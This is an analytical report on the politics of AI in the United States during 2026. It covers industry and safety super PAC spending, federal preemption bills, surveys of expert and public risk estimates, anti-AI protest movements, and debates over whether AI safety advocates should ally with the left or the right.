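Leading the Future chose Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how Bores first became known as an underdog whom technology money was trying to defeat, until the other half of the industry supported him. Some of the attacks had little to do with AI and focused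 on immigration, which was a more useful partisan cue in a Democratic primary. Bores had once worked for the data company Palantir, and advertisements blamed him for its contracts with immigration enforcement, although one of Leading the Future's donors had co-founded the company.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's opponents could hardly call the result a defeat for it. He had been the favourite from the start, so the result was not clearly a victory for Leading the Future either. Leicht thinks the main effect was on other politicians. Congressional leaders began advising members not to take any position on AI, because races that attracted AI money tended to become races about AI.

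### The November midterms

After New York the networks became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Some of the closer races where they did spend were:

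| Candidate | Backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican), Montana House | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida House | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (Republican), Florida House | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
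| Pete Ricketts (Republican), Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

In the race between Moskowitz and Singer, the group that wanted stricter AI rules was supporting the Republican, and the group funded by Andreessen was supporting the Democrat.

The spending as a whole was more partisan. By late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups sceptical of AI had spent about $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Newsweek also scored every member of Congress from one, for a sceptic, to five, for a booster. The parties split clearly on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but not on most other AI questions. Jacobson and colleagues would predict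 this split, because data centres raise questions about electricity bills, land and pollution on which the parties already disagreed.

Graham had said in a debate that America needed to build data centres, which were unpopular with voters. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a normally safe Republican seat by more than four points. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) partly attributes the Democrats' winning control of Congress to voters' anger over data centres. It is hard to say how much this anger mattered, since Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up. The networks' results are hard to interpret for the same reason, as most Republicans backed by either side lost, whichever AI policy they preferred.

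Win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won 86 of its 93 races largely by choosing easy ones. It won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

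### Two Democratic plans for the next Congress

Trahan and Obernolte replaced their failed draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new requirements for AI developers to publish information about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan went further and proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Carson had demanded much the same in June. Broadband Breakfast calls the FRONTIER Act the leading bill on preemption for the new House.

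Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want much more. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress in September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development*, 2026). The act would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026).

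Sanders tried to keep the issue out of party politics. At a Washington event covered in Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026), he called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and told AI executives to stop funding super PACs. But a ban and a new federal department are among the strictest policy tools available, and Republican legislators were wary even of asking Illinois employers for statistics. Democrats have not united behind the bill either. Casar said in September that Congress was closer than ever to "breaking the dam" on serious protections. By November, his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI, probably because the full ban lacked support in both parties.

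Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills need sixty votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them, so either plan would need Republican votes. Trahan's may be easier to pass because companies would mostly disclose information and submit to checks under it. But it would leave New York and Illinois free to go further, which Leading the Future wants a national standard to prevent.

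## Do elites, experts and protest movements see the risk differently?

Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because he thinks it might kill everyone, and his evidence comes mostly from scientists and executives who build AI. Critics who call AI risk an elite worry can therefore point to his own sources. Experts also think a major AI disaster is more likely than the public does. But the public is more worried than experts about jobs, and people who protest against AI rarely want what the executives want.

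### How likely is catastrophe?

Some of the higher estimates come from people who run AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei's chance of "doom" as 10 to 25 percent and Musk's as 10 to 30, close to Hinton's 10 to 20. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 0.01 percent. The list is only a rough guide, because some people meant extinction and others a permanent loss of control, and because one of its sources is PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Musk has suggested that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him.

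Outsiders and some insiders find it odd that people who fear advanced AI are building it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the remark from a survey of 17 AI safety experts about their field's mistakes.

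Employees have become more outspoken too. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, kept his job after agreeing that AI could kill humanity. He put the chance of that happening in the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

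AI researchers as a whole are less worried. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it named no mechanism by which people would die. His complaint about precision is reasonable, but a researcher who thought the idea baseless could have answered zero. The survey's age is a bigger problem. Grace ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

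More recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked about the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

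Much of the disagreement is about speed, which the expert panel has probably underestimated. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, in May, METR reported that an Anthropic model could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

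Experts gave much higher figures in another study, partly because it used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds and let them read each other's reasons between rounds. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the second threshold.

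| Who answered | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
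| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI by 2050 | 62% |
| The public, 2026 | The same | 35% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison in the table because both groups answered the same question, and the experts' figure is nearly twice the public's. But people outside the field do not necessarily dismiss extreme dangers. In the September poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, although it is easier to agree that a risk is "moderate" than to put a percentage on it.

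Politicians seldom offer percentages. After Coxon resigned, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reports. Ted Cruz, who a year earlier had championed the failed proposal to ban state AI laws, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails, while Trump called them a hoax the same month.

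### Which harms matter most?

The 272 experts shared concerns with both AI safety and the left. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to imagine that governments and companies had taken practical precautions, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, including inequality and unemployment as well as environmental harm. They held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and thought users and the general public were most exposed to them. Lovely's argument in *Jacobin* rests on the same mismatch between those responsible and those exposed.

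Even people who work on existential risk have moved towards worries about power. In survey answers shared in February 2026, 59 leaders in that field gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, far above the median among ordinary AI researchers. But 73 percent wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly against spending more on preventing a takeover by AI itself.

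Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, shared by 64 percent of respondents overall. Fifty-six percent feared that people would come to depend on AI for thinking. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 survey that Transformer cites. This is compatible with the September poll, because people can believe in a danger and still worry more about making a living.

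Experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the American public expect that effect to be positive. The gap is almost as wide on the economy, at 69 to 21 percent. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to be good for the United States overall.

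Experts expect both more disasters and more benefits from AI than the public does, possibly because they expect it to become more powerful. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published the survey. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 percent of employees and only 39 percent of the public thought it would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

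Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The employees have a financial interest in AI's success and use it all day, so their forecasts may be inflated, but they don't appear to be more optimistic about what automation would do to employment. If the public came to share their forecasts, people would probably fear for their jobs more than they do now.

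Politicians and citizens seem to have different theories of how technology affects workers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. It uses latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Politicians most often saw technology as a complement to workers, in the way a spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive. Citizens were more likely to see it as a substitute, in the way a ticket machine replaces a clerk. The two views also went with different policy preferences. Politicians favoured long-term responses, while citizens preferred protection against immediate harm.

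These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups, so factors such as politicians having more education don't fully explain them. Politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in places where earlier automation had been heavy, which suggests that seeing automation's effects can change a politician's mind. The surveys covered economic effects, however, not whether Canadian mayors fear that AI could cause human extinction.

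### Values or forecasts?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, examines where arguments about AI diverge. If people disagree because they want different things, more evidence will not help much. The study used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show popular in the technology industry. Language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, filled in unstated premises, and labelled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196.

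The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair agreed on everything else. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns for each topic below would match.

| Type of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
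|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On both topics, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will do and how. LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. But that sample was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

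The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of the culture wars, but it comes from one podcast whose guests are mostly experts or close to them. People from the same social world may share values that the rest of the country does not. In one of the study's examples, Altman and the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio agreed on the show that AI would eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements concerned values, such as whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. A union organiser and an executive could likewise agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether such help is urgent.

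### Who protests, and what they want

On a Saturday in March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a woman with a megaphone and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Transformer reports that the actual crowd was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". They wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did the same. The demand was modest, since a company could make the promise and carry on until all its rivals agreed.

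Other opponents of AI differ from this crowd in who they are and in what they ask for:

| Movement | Who takes part | Main demand | Usual tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Volunteers worried about extinction | A treaty to pause the most powerful AI | Legal protests, lobbying |
| Stop AI | A small group of activists around San Francisco | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
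| Data centre opponents | Local residents of every political persuasion | No data centre nearby, or a moratorium | Council meetings, ballot measures |
| Trade unions | Millions of workers | A say in how employers use AI | Contracts, strikes, lobbying |
| Socialist groups | Tens of thousands of activists | Public ownership or democratic control | Elections, local campaigns |

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries. Stop AI agrees with it about the danger but is willing to break the law nonviolently. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in November 2025 an investigator for the San Francisco public defender served Altman with a subpoena on stage in connection with the members' trial. Both groups are tiny, and their supporters are unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports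 that before a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers.

Data centre opponents are far more numerous. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, had counted 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025, well before the 41 ballot measures of November 2026. In an interview with Hayes, Brian Merchant described cattle ranchers, environmentalists, student activists and union members turning up to the same council meetings. Some critics dismiss them as people who just don't want a large building near their homes. Merchant thinks they are working-class communities discovering that someone richer and more powerful wants their land, water and electricity and offers little in return. Both descriptions probably fit some of the protesters, and most of them can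 object to higher electricity bills without having a view on superintelligence.

Unions have the most members and the most practical power. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, represents about 15 million workers and wants employers to bargain over AI. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days, partly over automation, and later won a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have lobbied for laws requiring a human in every autonomous truck. But construction unions often support data centres because their members build them, so a moratorium would take work away from some union members.

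Socialists disagree about whether to fear AI or take it over. Local chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America, the country's largest socialist organisation, have joined campaigns against data centres. In New York in 2026, activists held a "Summer of Ludd", a week of protests and events against large technology companies. Merchant told Hayes that AI safety advocates were not really concerned about the harms already happening. But he acknowledged that they kept proposing more transparency and outside checks, which the companies resisted. He seemed to want these measures too.

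### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous two years. Within two days police arrested two more people, who reportedly had no connection with him, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

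PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it. Transformer reports that the people who cheered were mostly outside the movement, and that many posted approving jokes on Instagram under their own names. They seemed to be angry at a billionaire rather than afraid of AI.

Safety groups had already dealt with violent language among their own allies. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Recordings had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a man once associated with Stop AI. The group said it had warned the police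 and the companies about him.

### Turning the warnings against the companies

Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

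The suit puts the companies in an awkward position, because defending the warnings helps the plaintiffs show that the product is dangerous, and disowning them supports the critics who always called them marketing. The companies can still argue that a risk is not yet an injury. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm at issue is possible future extinction, although non-profits can sometimes count what they spent responding to a company's conduct. Whatever the court decides, a group from the consumer movement has adopted the central claim of AI safety, which many on the left had dismissed as a billionaire's fantasy.

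### Is AI risk an elite worry?

The fear of losing control of AI began among the elite. Wiener and Good were eminent mathematicians, and rich men later paid for the Singularity Institute. That history is weak evidence of whether the fear is justified or who will eventually share it. Physicists were among the first to warn about nuclear weapons, and the campaign against those weapons became one of the largest movements on the left.

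AI safety has been slower to find a following, partly by choice. For years its leaders preferred private meetings with officials and executives because they feared publicity would start an AI race. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Some safety advocates still prefer to work quietly. Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the protest group Humans First, answered that Congress will legislate for whoever turns up. McCoy thinks a group of unaccountable billionaires is the underlying cause of the problems with jobs, children and data centres that people protest about.

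Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, have moved somewhat closer to McCoy's position. For decades they treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but in February 2026 they met Sanders at their offices in Berkeley, and the next month Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic.

On remedies, radicals are closer to Yudkowsky than to the executives. Stop AI, Sanders and Yudkowsky all want a ban, while Altman and Amodei ask for rules under which they can keep building. But much of the left wants something different. If a government took over the AI companies, gave workers seats on the boards and ran the data centres on solar power, many socialists and trade unionists would be pleased, but PauseAI would still be protesting. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would give PauseAI what it wants, but employers could go on replacing staff with the models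 they already had.

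## Can left and right oppose advanced AI together?

Groups that want different things from AI policy can still unite against something they all dislike. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, has tried to unite such groups against superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

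The names attracted more attention than the text, as the title of O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025) suggests. Other signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cites the signature of Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early adviser to Trump, as further evidence of worry among the religious right. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

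The statement could attract so many signatories partly because it gives no reasons. A note above it lists dangers from "human economic obsolescence" to extinction, and signatories could choose among them. They also understood the prohibition differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary. Proof that engineers could control a superintelligence might therefore satisfy Russell but probably not Moore.

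The institute also released a poll of American adults. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, another 34 percent wanted to wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 percent favoured unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can want rules for AI and still want America to build superintelligence first.

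### Thirty-three principles

In March 2026 the institute tried a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. A coalition wrote them in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The declaration repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds others from AI safety, such as off-switches and a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Its principles against monopolies and for sharing AI's wealth could appeal to left-wing groups, and those that protect family and faith communities and deny AI legal personhood could appeal to religious conservatives. The coalition also wants criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that causes catastrophic harm.

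More than 900 people and 313 organisations have endorsed the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. Meredith Whittaker endorsed it although she had called existential risk a ghost story, presumably because she cares about the principles on privacy and corporate power. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed too, although his team is trying to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". Since both of them accepted the text, it probably doesn't commit its signatories to much.

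The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement. It wanted stronger rights to collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The declaration calls for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but it never mentions unions or China.

In the Future of Life Institute's polling on the principles, 83 percent of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, which is hard to disagree with. The 69 percent support for prohibiting superintelligence until somebody proves it safe is more informative, although the institute campaigns for that policy. In February it had also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, starting in five states, to take the argument beyond Washington and Silicon Valley.

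### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute brought left and right together at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Curi's *Scoop* (2026) had announced that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, would join Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon there. The programme also included religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI's bias against women, a standard concern of AI ethics.

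Bannon followed Sanders on stage and said the senator had done "a great job of summarizing the risk", according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. He accused AI executives of wanting the public to carry the risk, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits. Lovely had made nearly the same complaint in *Jacobin*. But the two speakers disagreed about what to do:

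| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI escapes human control and eliminates tens of millions of jobs | Potential catastrophe, with a downside like a "bottomless pit" |
| Whom he blames | A handful of very rich people, and Congress under both parties | Technology "oligarchs" |
| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No access to American chips or technology |
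| Who should act | Congress | The president |

Left-wing and right-wing critics of AI may agree because both are populists. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that it is useful to see the American debate about AI as populism against institutionalism. They think Trump's order on AI broke with his movement's populism by favoring economic elites over consumer protection. According to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, Bannon had warned Trump of the political damage, saying that technology billionaires "actually unite the populist left and right". AI safety groups fit awkwardly into this alliance because for years they preferred meeting privately with officials to attacking elites.

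### Would their remedies work together?

Sanders and Bannon both have to answer the objection that slowing down would let China win. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, raised it on the day of the Assembly. He was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race". Sanders proposes a treaty under which China would slow down too, while Bannon's plan would leave China without the chips to catch up, giving America time to regulate its own companies.

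Each plan depends on something doubtful. Sanders's plan requires the Chinese government to stop its own developers and let foreigners verify that it has. There is a little evidence that the government is interested. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post on a rationalist forum, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". But giving a speech is much easier for Xi than admitting inspectors. Bannon's plan requires export controls to work far better than they have so far, since in Raschka's comparison the best downloadable Chinese model was only months behind the best closed ones. Even perfect controls would only delay a Chinese superintelligence, and if it escaped control it would endanger Americans as well.

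A president could try to combine the plans by offering China chips in return for inspections, or by threatening to cut off supplies if it refused. Bannon seems to have ruled this out. Curi quotes him asking America to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home, which would leave little to bargain with.

Their disagreement over whether to act through Congress or the president is easier to resolve, because an executive order could come first and a law later. Bannon expects legislation to take too long, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. But the order would have to come from Trump, who had dismissed the risks as a hoax the day before, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's. Sanders's plan also depends on Trump, because Sanders wants him to negotiate the treaty.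 Sanders called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" and asked him to negotiate at a summit with Xi the following week.

Whether the alliance can survive these differences depends on its goal. Allies can block a bill for different reasons, as they did with the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. But they can pass one only if every ally whose votes are needed prefers it to doing nothing. Required audits and legal liability for harm to children might meet that condition. A superintelligence ban that bound only American companies might not, since Bannon could see it as helping China.

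Leicht calls the coalition against preemption "almost impossibly broad" and thinks it is far better at blocking laws than at negotiating them. The Pro-Human coalition has much the same membership. The Future of Life Institute organises all three of its main efforts, so it is hard to tell how much of the coalition would remain if the institute stopped paying for meetings and advertisements.

### The case for a single cause

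Some safety advocates think the movement should make fewer political commitments. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on a rationalist forum, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth. Between television appearances, she posts frequently about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how serious the asteroid can be if she has time for zoning, and they may conclude that the asteroid is just another political cause.

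The essayist accepts that AI safety is political, because advocates want treaties and controls on computing power. This is "load-bearing" politics, which the cause can't do without. Opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East are "hobby politics", and each one costs the movement credibility with people who disagree. The argument has three main premises:

1. Safety advocates share a reputation, so one person's opinions affect how people see the rest.
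2. Opponents will try to make the issue partisan and will use whatever advocates give them.
3. The movement needs Republican support, because Republicans hold power now and may hold it again.

The essayist therefore proposes that safety organisations take no position on other issues, that prominent advocates keep their other causes private, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

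The essayist's main example, climate change, only partly supports the argument. The essayist attributes the party divide first to industries that paid to make climate change look left-wing, and then to remedies that resembled what the left already wanted. Activists would not have prevented either by staying silent about other issues. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican voters reacted against leading Democrats' messages about climate change itself. Activists' opinions on other subjects may have widened the divide, but there is less evidence for that.

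It is also hard to say which political causes are essential to opposing advanced AI. If mass automation could permanently strip most people of their influence, labour law is part of preventing an existential risk. Someone who worries only about a machine that disobeys its makers will see labour law as a separate cause. The Future of Life Institute has in effect rejected the essayist's approach by taking up more causes to broaden its support. Transformer gives a reason to do so, arguing that protests with cautious demands about future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

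### The case for joining the left

Other advocates, including some effective altruists, think it is too late to stay nonpartisan. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will affect nearly every part of society, and American parties take sides on anything that important.
2. AI's promoters have already chosen the right.
3. Opposition will therefore settle on the left, which already distrusts big business and favours regulation.
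4. If safety advocates stay away, a left-wing movement against AI will grow without them and may ignore loss of control.

They conclude that the movement should join the left, especially organised labour, while it can still influence the left's demands. One reader's reply to the single-cause essay added that an earlier alliance would have kept safety-minded people out of the AI companies. In this reader's view, these people lacked the left's suspicion of the profit motive, took jobs at the companies to work on alignment and became "enablers" of the race.

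Some events support this side. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found in mid-2026 that views in Congress largely tracked party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach. Newsweek's later scores showed a clear split only on data centres, so the divide may depend on the question. The Biden years also pose a problem for the single-cause argument, because safety advocates then concentrated on technical proposals, and many Republicans turned against these once a Democratic president had adopted them. The day after the Assembly, Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

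The second premise is less secure. Leading the Future funds candidates in both parties, and Governors Newsom and Hochul insisted on weaker laws than their legislatures had passed. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that party strategists had advised Democrats running in the midterms not to antagonise pro-AI interests. If safety advocates joined the Democrats, the party's leaders might still want the industry's money more than the advocates' support.

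The single-cause essayist's main reply is that much of the left considers AI a scam, so an alliance would tie the movement to people who reject its central premise. This objection weakened when Sanders made loss of control his main reason for a ban, but it still applies to some of his allies. A reader's comment on the post about the 2028 primaries describes Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as dismissive of the technology, which she calls a bubble, even though she proposes a sweeping moratorium on data centres. The moratorium would end once Congress passed a list of measures, including worker protections and reviews of AI models before release. Safety advocates might consider those reviews inadequate, but their allies would already have what they wanted.

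An exclusive alliance with the left would also make federal law harder to pass, because most bills will still need Republican votes.

### The price of working with the right

Allies on the right also bring problems. The reader who favoured joining the left described the right's approach as "go industry, go war", meaning that its talk of beating China speeds up the AI race. The essayist replied that some Republicans, such as Hawley and DeSantis, worry about AI. Both are correct about part of the right, and Bannon fits both descriptions because he fears the technology and wants to defeat China.

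Working with national populists may also drive away people who joined the movement because of discrimination or surveillance. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, defends accepting "ideological discomfort" to build a broad coalition and points out that Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. His example also shows the risk, since he was criticized for his nationalist past for years, and in 2021 Amnesty International briefly stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience because of things he had said.

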